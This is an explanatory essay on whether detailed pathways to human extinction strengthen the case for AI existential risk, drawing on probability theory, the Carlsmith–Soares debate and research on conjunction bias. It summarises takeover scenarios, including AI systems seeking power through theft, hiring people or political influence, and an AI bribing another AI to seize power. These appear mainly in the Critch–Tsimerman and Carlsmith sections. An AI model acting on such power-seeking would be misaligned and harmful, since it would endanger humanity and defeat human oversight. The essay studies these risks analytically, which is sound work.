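# Does a detailed pathway to human extinction strengthen or weaken the case for existential risk from AI?

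## What is being asked, and what counts as a detailed pathway

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or another disaster from which humanity never recovers. The worry is years old but has only recently reached a mass audience. In September 2026, after AI researchers said publicly that AI had some chance of killing off humanity within a decade, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* asked the question that such warnings usually provoke: "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" It answered briefly that people might turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it.

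People who worry about extinction from AI disagree about whether a longer, more specific account of how it would happen strengthens the warning, and a short exchange on an internet forum shows why. One participant complained that most writing on AI risk glosses over how the killing would happen. They understood that the method is hard to know in advance and supposedly makes no difference, but thought the omission made the argument less persuasive. They then admitted that they had several specific world-ending scenarios in mind and found them quite plausible, but had kept them private for fear that publishing them would make someone more likely to carry them out. They asked at what point the benefit of publishing outweighs that fear.

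Another participant replied that such scenarios should be published. They argued that governments and large companies have probably already thought of most realistic ones, that almost no reader could act on one, and that open discussion might lead to preventive laws. They also argued that silence would leave the ideas with the people who understand AI best, including any who mean harm.

Neither of them asked whether the scenarios were any good. They may well contain mistakes, and nobody else can find the mistakes while one person keeps the scenarios private.

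A writer on another forum made a related complaint about a conversation that goes in circles. Someone argues that AI will improve itself until it becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and will then kill everyone. A listener asks how. The first person replies that the method doesn't matter, much as one can know that a chess champion will win without knowing the moves. Occasionally someone does propose a method, critics explain why it wouldn't work, and they are told they have missed the point. The writer thought that one side treats intelligence as though it included power over the physical world, where anyone trying to kill everyone would face practical obstacles. The writer wanted people to identify the easiest routes to extinction, block them, and monitor those that may become easier.

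Other readers of this literature have noticed the same gap. *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, found a great deal about what advanced AI is, when it will arrive and why it may be hard to direct, but fewer articles than expected on the specific scenarios that end in catastrophe. In academic work, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a "notable lack" of step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its present abilities to threatening humanity. This is probably partly because a concrete story takes a long time to write and is almost certainly wrong in its details. A reader with the right background will spot the error and may hold it against the whole argument.

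### The catastrophe and the route to it

The extinction people fear is premature extinction. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will one day run out of usable energy.

Existential catastrophe includes human extinction, but also a permanent loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future. The second part of this definition follows a usage that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2013. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that this usage includes collapses that leave survivors but allow no recovery. In Greaves's examples, a nuclear war or a pandemic might permanently reduce a much smaller humanity to subsistence, or a totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Loss of control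 over AI, in which AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it, would also count as an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

What an account has to explain depends on the outcome it describes. An account of extinction must explain how even the last survivors die, wherever they are hiding. A permanent takeover can leave billions of people alive, but the account must explain why nobody ever reverses it. Greaves observes that somebody judging a takeover soon afterwards could not be certain it was permanent. Public discussion often blurs the two outcomes. According to Axios, some people who talk about AI "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, estimates a 10 to 25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome". A convincing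 route to social collapse might support his estimate while doing little to support the claim that everyone will die.

A pathway is a chain of causes leading from AI systems to a stated catastrophe. Chin uses terms from safety engineering to divide these chains into three parts. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, an *event* is an occurrence or change in circumstances, and a *consequence* is what the event leads to. In one of Chin's examples, the hazard is AI with general abilities, the event is AI displacing human labour, and the consequence is humans losing their autonomy.

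Chin works through six kinds of risk in this way, and only one of the six chains ends in human extinction. The biological chain, for instance, ends in mass injury and loss of life. The chain that reaches extinction begins with a superintelligent AI. Chin took its steps from a work of fiction and grants that some readers may find the route unrealistic. The paper assigns no probabilities to any of the six chains, so even a complete diagram leaves open how likely its final outcome is.

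### Three levels of detail

People who argue about "detail" often mean different things by it. Suppose someone warns the manager of a small bank that thieves could rob it this year. That is an outcome claim, because it gives a result but no method. The equivalent for AI is the statement that AI could cause human extinction.

A causal account describes the steps and what each requires. In a bank robbery, for example, an employee lets slip when the cash delivery comes, the thieves wait near the side entrance, the guard leaves his post to sign for the delivery, and for a few minutes nobody in the street calls the police. The bank's manager can check every part of this account by asking whether employees know the schedule and whether the guard really leaves the door, but a stranger could not use it to rob the bank.

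Operational detail is information that would help someone carry out a step, such as the hour of the delivery, the name of the talkative employee, or the code for the side door.

Operational detail is the clearest example of an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011) defines in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His example is a burglar who knows where a household keeps its money and when the family will be home. But the line between a causal account and operational detail depends partly on the reader. Bostrom warns that a general idea, even without data, can be enough to guide someone with the right preparation. An experienced thief, for example, might learn something useful from the story about the side entrance.

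The word "true" in the definition matters because a sound scenario might be far more useful to an attacker than one that could never work. The first forum participant withheld their scenarios because they found them plausible, so the accounts that would count most as evidence were also the ones that felt least safe to share.

A text's length is a poor guide to which level it has reached. A scenario can devote many pages to company rivalries and government meetings, then cover human extinction in one sentence. The second forum writer suspected something like this of AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and of similar stories, which seemed to focus mainly on how AI becomes superintelligent. Such a text may offer barely more than an outcome claim about the killing itself.

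### What "strengthen the case" can mean

A description's evidential strength is how far it *should* change a careful reader's probability. In the bank example, the story about the side entrance might rightly make a careful listener think a robbery more probable. If the manager checks and finds that the guard does leave his post, the manager has reason to worry more than before. But if a second guard turns out to stand there all morning, the manager has reason to worry less.

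A pathway's persuasive strength is how far it actually changes what people believe or support. The story might frighten the bank's directors into paying for better security whether or not the guard ever leaves the door.

The manager might also use it to decide which lock to change. And it might affect the risk itself, raising it if a thief reads the details first and lowering it if the manager does.

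How well something supports a claim of risk is separate from how alarming it is, how much it helps with prevention, and whether it should be published. An insurer's records of how often thieves rob similar branches would be good evidence that a bank is at risk, even though they describe no method and the directors would probably find them dull. A heist film set in the same bank would alarm the directors without being evidence of anything. A note containing the delivery times and the door code would be excellent evidence that the bank has a problem, and the manager could use it to see exactly what to fix, but nobody should make it public.

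Writing about AI splits in the same way. A contributor to *Warning shots*, a forum discussion of what would make the world get serious about AI, argued that a warning has to be visceral but "need not be real", and recommended hypothetical scenarios in text, in video and perhaps as a video game. The contributor wanted these scenarios to rest on sound predictions. But visceral detail affects belief directly, and a game could be just as visceral if its predictions were bad. Bostrom describes the general mechanism, in which a vivid description can trigger psychological processes that stay dormant when a reader meets the same event in dry prose.

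The bare claim that AI could kill everyone is least useful for deciding how to prevent it, because it doesn't show the trade-offs between preventing one disaster and preventing another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on ways the arrival of advanced AI could go badly, argues for comparing scenarios partly because a measure against one may make another worse, especially when the choice is between controlling AI and distributing it. For example, keeping the most powerful systems in very few hands might deny them to terrorists but also make a permanent dictatorship easier.

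Chin's chains similarly help show when to act. If humans lose control suddenly, to a superintelligent system, the useful measures come early, such as halting development as AI approaches dangerous levels of automated research. If they lose it gradually because AI does most of the work, early measures are hard to apply, since people want capable AI, and much of the effort has to go into managing how society adopts it. A pathway can be useful in this way even if it is fairly improbable, provided that blocking it takes few resources.

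Bostrom raised the possibility that thinking about existential risk does more harm than good, because a person with a good idea will want to share it. He did not think this was the likely result, but when he wrote that "one likes to believe" such work reduces risk on balance, he was expressing a hope rather than reporting a finding.

### A deliberate answer to "But how?"

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) was written to answer the many people who respond "But how?" when hundreds of scientists, developers and public figures warn of extinction from AI. Andrew Critch works on AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician at the University of Toronto. They define *omnicide* as an event that kills all or almost all humans.

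They sort such events by whose intent to kill lies behind them, if anyone's, and tell one story for each of five categories:

- **Nobody's.** Robots acquire legal rights and take over the economy and then politics. Farmland becomes worth more under solar panels, and most of the remaining humans starve.
- **States'.** Countries hand their border defences to fleets of drones with automatic rules for retaliation. One violation triggers a deeper one, and the fighting spreads into a world war.
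- **Institutions'.** Robotics companies grow self-sufficient and come to blows with governments. One of them releases a biological weapon, hoping to bargain with a vaccine that only it holds, and the bargaining fails.
- **Individuals'.** Small groups who want humanity gone rehearse a global attack in simulated worlds, with AI assistants, and then carry it out.
- **The AI's own.** A social media system obtains a more general AI by bribery, and the two take power after a war. Once their robot economy no longer needs people, they use up the living world, humans included, as raw material.

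The categories logically cover every possible omnicide, because either no one meant to kill or the intent was held by a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. If a case fits two categories, Critch and Tsimerman put it in the earlier one. They count an intent to kill only some people as intent if nearly everyone dies as a result, by analogy with how the law treats a murderer whose act kills bystanders.

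This completeness helps anyone planning prevention, since humanity has to avoid all five to survive, but it has no bearing on how likely omnicide is. A five-way division of all possible omnicides would be just as complete if the chance of any omnicide were one in a billion. And because each story is a single example, refuting the one about drones doesn't rule out omnicide through other wars between states.

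Critch and Tsimerman's reason for publishing openly is mostly social. They argue that preventing omnicide takes a degree of common knowledge that it is plausible. Each person may privately see that the scenarios make sense and still feel odd being the one to bring them up. Large institutions also need some public support before they can act, and they hope that public stories will help to create it. On this argument, a story could be useful without giving anybody new evidence, because it would let people say aloud what they already thought. That is a respectable purpose, but it presupposes that the scenarios make sense, and a reader who doubts this will also want the stories to supply evidence.

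The paper's scope is narrower than existential catastrophe. It leaves out extinction through falling birth rates because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent. Its definition of omnicide also excludes any takeover that large numbers of people survive. The paper proposes no solutions, because most solutions raise the political question of who should hold the power to prevent a catastrophe.

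The stories give a lot of detail about social and political causes, such as who comes to depend on whom, why legislatures stall, and how loyalties shift from country to employer. They give much less detail about the killing itself. This avoids publishing operational information, but it also leaves gaps where a sceptic would look. In the story about small groups, Critch and Tsimerman acknowledge that a plan to kill everyone would normally have many steps at which it could fail. The groups then practise in simulation until they have worked out all the potential problems. That assumes the groups can get past those steps, which is what some people who ask "But how?" doubt.

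## How added detail changes the probability

Every extra step in a plan to kill everyone makes the whole plan less likely to succeed. The rule behind this is the conjunction rule. For any two claims A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

The probability that two claims are both true is never higher than the probability that the first is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a story about AI has five steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones. The whole story then has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, even though each step seemed likely. If the author adds that the AI belongs to a company in California, and this is 50% likely given the rest of the story, the probability falls to about 0.16.

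Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of the best-known people to argue that AI will probably kill everyone. He is also a stern critic of detailed predictions. In *Burdensome Details*, he tells readers to feel every added detail as a burden that needs its own support. He imagines a futurist who predicts a nanotechnological war after China refuses to abide by an international agreement, and he asks how the futurist knows that it will be China. He also warns that a good argument for one claim in a story tends to make the rest of the story seem more believable. Experiments have found that people often rate a more detailed story as more likely than a simpler one, even though adding a detail can never make a story more probable.

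Some details leave the probability unchanged, because the rule allows the two probabilities to be equal. "AI kills everyone" already includes the people on remote islands, so mentioning that the islanders die too adds no new requirement. Specifying how they die does lower the probability. Whether a detail spells out an existing requirement or picks one of several possibilities matters a good deal for the estimates discussed below.

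### Named routes and unnamed ones

It would be a mistake to conclude that extinction becomes less likely when somebody describes it in detail. When the author put the company in California, the story lost about 0.16 of probability, but that 0.16 still belongs to stories that are identical except that the company is somewhere else. The total is a sum over all the distinct routes:

P(extinction) = P(route 1) + P(route 2) + … + P(all the routes nobody has named).

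Adding detail to an extinction scenario makes that exact version less likely, but the total probability of extinction stays the same because the scenario's variants account for the difference. Yudkowsky suspects that people misjudge this because they take an outcome stated without a cause to mean that it happens for no reason, when it means that it happens for any reason. So a critic who shows that a published scenario is very unlikely still has to show that the objection applies to its variants.

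Engineers faced the problem of unnamed routes when estimating the dangers of nuclear power. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) proposed that a risk is a complete set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. Each scenario is a category, such as "pipe break", which covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. The categories mustn't overlap, or the analyst will count the same accident twice. Kaplan and Garrick also objected to the common formula of probability times consequence, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. In a list of AI scenarios, keeping consequences separate from likelihood would prevent a likely but survivable disaster from being counted as evidence of extinction.

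Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an analysis of nuclear accidents, had complained that the real list of scenarios is infinite while any analysis is finite. They were worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and added a category, "other", for everything not already listed. This makes the list logically complete, much as Critch and Tsimerman's five categories are, but somebody still has to decide how probable "other" is. Kaplan and Garrick pointed out that one piece of evidence is always available. No scenario in this category has happened yet, since otherwise it would be on the list.

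That evidence has some value for reactors, which have been running for years, but much less for extinction from AI. Nobody would survive an extinction to update the list, and most of the scenarios need AI systems that don't exist yet, so we would expect not to have seen them whether or not they are likely. The "other" category may therefore hold a large share of the total, and writing more scenarios cannot show that it is empty. Kaplan and Garrick rejected the critics' conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because the list of scenarios for any alternative would also be incomplete. People who want to keep building AI can make the same argument, as can people who want to stop.

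### When a pathway counts as evidence

A description can strengthen the case for existential risk by adding to what somebody knows, which is what Kaplan and Garrick take a probability to measure. In their example, a man in Los Angeles doesn't know that somebody has put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would say there was no risk in reaching for his letters, and anyone who knew about the snake would disagree. People might likewise learn of a danger they didn't know about from a sound pathway to extinction.

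A workable pathway is a series of steps by which AI could really cause human extinction. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose a careful reader initially gives a probability of 0.3 that at least one workable pathway exists. Authors then submit their pathways to independent review, in which qualified people with no stake in the result look for mistakes. If workable pathways exist, there is a 0.6 chance that one passes. If none exists, there is still a 0.1 chance that a flawed one passes.

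Suppose there are 1,000 worlds that look the same to the reader before the review. A workable pathway exists in 300 of them, and one passes the review in 180 of those 300. In the other 700, no workable pathway exists, but a bad one passes in 70. A pathway therefore passes in 250 worlds, and a workable one exists in 180 of those. On learning that a pathway has passed, the reader should raise the probability that a workable one exists from 0.3 to 0.72.

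If the reviewers are instead lenient and let a bad pathway through half the time, a pathway passes in 350 of the 700 worlds where none works, as well as in the same 180 as before. The reader's probability should then rise only from 0.3 to 0.34. The pathway could be word for word the same in both cases, but it was good evidence the first time because the reviewers would probably have rejected a bad one.

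If no submission passes the strict review, the reader should become less worried. That happens in 120 of the worlds with a workable pathway and in 630 of those without one, so the probability that a workable pathway exists falls to 0.16. This holds only if people submitted their best attempts, and some may have kept the most plausible ones private.

The strict review therefore has a 25% chance of raising the reader's probability to 0.72 and a 75% chance of lowering it to 0.16. Weighted by those chances, the average is exactly 0.3, the reader's starting probability. The expected probability after seeing any evidence equals the starting probability, which counts against the idea that a more concrete description reliably strengthens the case. A reader who is sure in advance that a pathway will survive review should already hold the higher probability. Without that certainty, the reader has to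 accept that adding detail may weaken the case.

The 0.1 also has to be the chance that any bad pathway passes review, counting all the pathways the reviewers see. If they see ten bad pathways and each has an independent 0.1 chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. A long search would then probably produce a convincing pathway to extinction even if none of them worked, so it matters how many were rejected.

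The claim that a workable pathway exists is much weaker than the claim that extinction will happen. A bank vault may be easy to open and still go a hundred years without a robbery. Someone, or some AI system, has to acquire the necessary abilities, attempt the pathway, and complete it before anybody stops them. Suppose extinction has a 2% chance of happening if a workable pathway exists and no chance otherwise. Passing the strict review would then raise the probability of extinction from 0.6% to about 1.4%. That more than doubles the risk, which is a large increase when everybody's lives are at stake, but the result is still far below the 72% probability that a workable pathway exists.

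### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a real estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion, and that make plans with a good understanding of how power would help them. He thought such systems might try to gain power over people because power helps with almost any objective. To estimate the probability that this would end in existential catastrophe by 2070, he split the question into six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones being true.

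Nate Soares of MIRI thought Carlsmith's estimate was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he gave his own off-the-cuff probabilities for the same premises, rounded to the nearest five percentage points.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 85% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
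| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six together | about 5% | about 69% |

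Carlsmith names no company, country or weapon in his premises. He was trying to list what the outcome requires, and if he got the requirements right, listing them does not make the outcome less likely. His 5% is the probability that people permanently lose power, which they could survive, so it is not a probability of extinction.

He is more concrete about how an AI system might gain power, for example by stealing money, hiring people or winning political influence. He included this list partly to show the obstacles. Scientific work can need laboratories and physical experiments, factories are hard to hide, and a system skilled at hacking would still have to beat the defences in place at the time. Partly because of these constraints, he didn't think success was certain. The detail made him less sure of one step in his own argument, even though he was worried about AI.

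Carlsmith asked readers to put very little weight on the exact numbers. When he used low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He had also invited readers to replace his estimate for the first premise with their own forecast of AI progress. A reader who is now certain that people will be able to build such systems by 2070, and changes nothing else, would get 8% instead of 5%.

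He also had a broader doubt. The whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future are usually wrong. The conjunction rule applies here too, because even a list of bare requirements may contain assumptions its author hasn't noticed.

### Whether multiplying the steps understates the risk

Yudkowsky calls the error he sees in estimates like this one the "multiple stage fallacy". Jeff Kaufman, a blogger whom Yudkowsky had accused of committing it, described the accusation and responded to it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

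Part of the criticism is that people don't properly imagine the earlier steps having happened when they estimate the later ones. Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's route to the 2016 Republican nomination into six "stages of doom". Yudkowsky suspected that Silver judged the late stages as if Trump were still the weak candidate Silver took him to be. But getting through the early stages would have shown that Trump was a strong candidate, with much better chances in the later ones.

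The error can be very large. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is careless about AI, in which case each of six steps towards catastrophe is 90% likely, and a 50% chance that it is careful, in which case each is 10% likely. Someone who doesn't know which world this is will give every step 50%, and multiplying six of those gives less than 2%. The right answer is about 27%, because in the careless world all six steps have a better than even chance of happening together. (These numbers are invented too.)

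Yudkowsky also complains that people overlook alternative ways of reaching a stage and tend to give middling probabilities. Anybody who lists enough stages can then drive the answer towards zero. Soares argued that if a person tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, the answer will drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

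Carlsmith anticipated much of this in the original report. He warned that the answer might depend on the number of premises, and that his figure was a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. In an appendix, he compressed the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. If using more premises had lowered his original estimate, this one should have been higher. But he had tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions, so this isn't much of a test.

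Soares's own numbers may be a slightly better example. He gave the premises of the three-premise version 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and he got 69% for the six-premise version. The extra steps lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, even though his views hadn't changed and he was watching for the effect. He took the drop as a sign that he was still underestimating the probabilities of the later steps. The distortion is real but much too small to explain the gap between 69% and 5%.

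Most of that difference comes from the third premise, about how hard it is to build AI that doesn't seek power, and the fifth, about whether people would contain power-seeking AI after a first disaster. If Carlsmith used Soares's numbers for those two and kept his own for the rest, his total would rise from 5% to 27%.

Soares argued that we probably wouldn't get a warning in which an AI system did a trillion dollars of damage without killing everybody, because few systems would be capable of the first but not the second. He also thought people would fail to act on such a warning, and pointed to how little the coronavirus pandemic had done to stop risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling. But he thought that if an AI system tried to kill everyone and killed 50 million people, the backlash would be extreme, perhaps including bans on research and threats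 of war against countries that continued it. He mentioned the reaction to the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

That exchange shows why it helps to split up the question. The two people could see which steps they disagreed about and bring evidence about each, but would have had little to discuss if they had said only "5%" and "69%". *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) takes this further by matching Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims, one of which is that some AI systems will know whether they are still in training.

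Kaufman gave a more practical defence. Yudkowsky had attacked his estimate for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, that he knew of only one main route to revival, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He conceded that it is hard to imagine surprising steps having already happened, and that his first attempt had given far too much weight to unspecified failures. Still, he thought the method was good in general. Businesses routinely use it to predict how many people will get through every stage of a sale, and he thought it worked much better there than guessing the final figure directly. However, businesses can check their predictions against actual sales, which nobody can do for extinction.

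The remaining dispute is about whether extinction or survival depends on several conditions all being met. Carlsmith had also estimated the chance that things go well, but in that version humanity survives if any one of the steps in his argument fails. Soares replied that this has the same bias, since a person who is reasonably uncertain about each of six chances of rescue will end up almost sure of being rescued. He suggested listing things that must all go right for humanity to survive, such as having at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem being fairly easy, and researchers being competent and concerned about it. Someone who gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put humanity's chance of survival at 22.5%.

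Carlsmith found the suggestion helpful but doubted that survival needs all three, since people might get through with less time or with worse researchers. He thought that some claims are a string of separate conditions while others only look like one, and that the skill lies in telling them apart. His example of the first kind was the prediction that a person will win the lottery and soon after be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. This seems right, and it means that each side has to show that the steps it lists are necessary, and can't settle the matter by pointing to the form of the other's argument.

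### Many routes with the same beginning

Soares, writing as So8res (2022), developed his side of this in a later post, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's, and "disjunctive" means that any one of several things would be enough to cause ruin. He argued that survival depends on a specific set of conditions, in reply to people who thought his prediction of catastrophe did. In his view, the world has to contain a safe way of using advanced AI, some leading organisation has to accept it and have time to carry it out, researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

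If there were ten such requirements and each had an independent 70% chance of being met, humanity's chance of survival would be under 3%. Soares admitted that the requirements aren't independent, because people competent enough to meet one are more likely to meet the others. Listing more requirements therefore can't push the chance of survival below the chance that humanity turns out to be much more competent about AI than he expects. Most of his pessimism comes from his judgment of humanity's competence, and the length of the list adds little.

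The commenter titotal noticed that Soares's list left out the premise that an early AI system that turned against people would win. Rob Bensinger, who had edited the post, replied that human intelligence is easy to surpass. His example was the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, which overtook some 2,500 years of human study after about 72 hours of playing against itself. He accepted that this was a strong hint rather than proof, since much of science depends on data from the physical world and Go doesn't. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes the related argument that AI skilled in science and engineering has many advantages over people, such as speed or mathematical ability, any one of which would let it pull ahead quickly.

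That may well be a good reason to think the AI would pull ahead. But it is a list of alternatives for a single step, and all of them depend on people first building such a system and failing to control its aims. Many of the published routes to extinction also depend on a shared earlier step. In three of Critch and Tsimerman's five stories (the starvation, the robotics companies and the AI's own takeover), machines first become able to run an economy without human workers. If that proved much harder than expected, all three would become less likely.

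The effect on the total can be large. Suppose someone lists ten routes to extinction and gives each a 5% chance, again with invented numbers. If no two routes could happen together, the total would be 50%. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. But if all ten need the same early step, and that step has a 20% chance, the total can't be more than 20%, however many routes the author adds. A reader who is reluctant to give any route less than 5% will reach an alarming total if the list is long enough. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* discusses this error, which is the reverse of Yudkowsky's fallacy, where a reader reaches a reassuring total by being reluctant to give any step more than 80%.

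Carlsmith's premises and Soares's alternatives can both be right if the routes to extinction share their early steps and divide later. In that case, another method of killing people raises the probability of extinction only if there was real doubt about whether the AI would find one. Suppose the early steps have a 10% chance of happening and the reader thinks they would lead to extinction half the time, for a total of 5%. Several convincing new methods might raise the 50% to 90%, and the total to 9%. If the reader already thought extinction was certain after the early steps, the new methods would not change the total.

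Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that pathway, but that claiming a reduction in the overall risk also requires checking the alternative routes and the weaknesses they share. Blocking one late method may do little if an AI system could switch to another, but blocking the beginning that the routes share would stop every route that depends on it, including any that nobody has described.

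## How added detail changes what people believe

People seldom apply the conjunction rule when they read a story. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how details affect belief, mostly by asking about elections, accidents and cars that won't start. Only a few experiments have dealt with AI risk, most of them recent.

### Why a longer story can seem likelier

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The first group's average answer was 0.14%. The second group's was 0.47%, more than three times as high, for an outcome that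 required everything the first one did and an invasion as well. (Both figures are geometric means, which a few very high answers distort less than they would an ordinary average.)

Students made the same mistake. Some gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others gave 3.1% to an equally deadly flood following an earthquake in California.

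Extra detail misleads people most when it seems to explain the outcome. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age described a second man instead, only 29% made the error.

Tversky and Kahneman think this happens because people find it easier to judge how likely an effect would be *if* its cause happened than how likely the two are together. A diplomatic break would be fairly likely after an invasion of Poland, and that likelihood raises people's estimate for the whole story. Readers of stories about AI may do something similar. If a story has an AI system secretly take over the world's armies and then kill everyone, a reader may notice that the killing would be easy by that stage and forget to ask how likely the takeover was.

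In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky drew on the Istanbul result to advise forecasters to be shocked by the word "and" in a prediction, and to cut the probability by a factor of at least four. That advice depends on the group who heard only about the diplomatic break being roughly right, which the experiment can't show. The two averages contradict each other, but either could be wrong. The first group may have answered 0.14% because they couldn't think of a reason for the superpowers to break off relations, and the mention of Poland may have given the second group one.

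There is some evidence that overlooked causes were part of the problem. The forecasters also considered a 30% fall in American oil consumption, giving it a probability of 0.22% on its own and 0.36% together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. The gap was smaller this time, and Tversky and Kahneman suggest this was because people already think of a price rise when they consider falling consumption.

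Tversky and Kahneman found a similar pattern with a fictional crime. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. Only 23% ranked "he killed an employee" above "he was a drug addict". In another group, the first finding said that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, and 50% ranked it above drug addiction. According to Tversky and Kahneman, adding a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself, and isn't something people would have thought of unprompted.

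Somebody who has never thought about how AI could kill everyone is probably in the same position as those students. Hearing a plausible route would raise their estimate of the risk, and some of that rise might be justified. But the route only has to *seem* plausible to have this effect. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a lawyer who fills gaps in the evidence with guesses about motive can make a case more convincing but less likely to be true. They thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but could be highly misleading as the main way of estimating a probability.

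### Causes that a list leaves out

A detailed story about one route may also make people forget the other routes. The best-known evidence comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), a study of how people use fault trees, or diagrams of the ways something can go wrong. The researchers asked students to imagine 100 occasions on which a car wouldn't start and to divide them among the possible causes. One group saw a diagram with six named causes, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a seventh category for all other problems. Two more groups saw diagrams that left out three of the six named causes.

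In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report results for the diagram that left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Students who saw the full diagram put 7.8% of failures under "other". Students who saw the shortened diagram should have put 46.8% there, because "other" now included the three missing causes, but their figure was only double the first group's. They attributed most of the missing failures, roughly 30% of all failures, to the battery, the fuel system and the engine, because those were the causes they could see. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

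*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) describes a follow-up experiment that tested several explanations for the error. Russo and Kolzow concluded that people made the error mainly because some causes came to mind more easily than others, and that uncertainty about which category a cause belonged to could add to the error.

If people treat routes to extinction as they treat faults in a car, an article that details one route will lead readers to give that route too much of the total probability and the unnamed routes too little. A reader who has attached nearly all of their worry to that one route will then lose nearly all of it when a critic finds a flaw in the story, even though the other routes are as likely as before.

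In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought that cars were less likely to fail to start for any reason. Similarly, people who hear that AI could cause extinction, but not how, might underestimate the danger. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, developed a general account of this effect, finding that people judge an event more probable when somebody "unpacks" it by listing its components. For example, people think a death from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" is more likely than a death from "natural causes". The two descriptions cover exactly the same deaths, because the list, unlike the invasion of Poland, adds no requirement.

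Tversky and Koehler tested whether people take the list as a hint from the researcher about what is likely. They asked people to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Nobody could think the researchers had chosen the digit for a reason, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Tversky and Koehler found that listing the ways an event might fail to happen has the opposite effect, lowering its judged probability. A campaigner who lists five routes to extinction will therefore probably raise an audience's estimate of the risk, and a sceptic who then lists five ways to stop a dangerous AI system will probably lower it, even if neither tells the audience anything new.

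So unpacking helps people consider possibilities they would otherwise miss, but a longer list can also lead them to overestimate the overall probability. The car studies compared people's answers with each other, not with records of real breakdowns, so we can't tell from them whether even the students with the full diagram were right. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a cause to be more important when it was split into two branches. A writer could exploit this by splitting "war between states" into a drone war, a cyberwar and a nuclear war, which might make war seem more threatening to readers. Adding further detail to the diagram had only small effects. That suggests the number of separate routes may matter more than how fully an author describes each one, though a result about cars is weak evidence for any claim about extinction.

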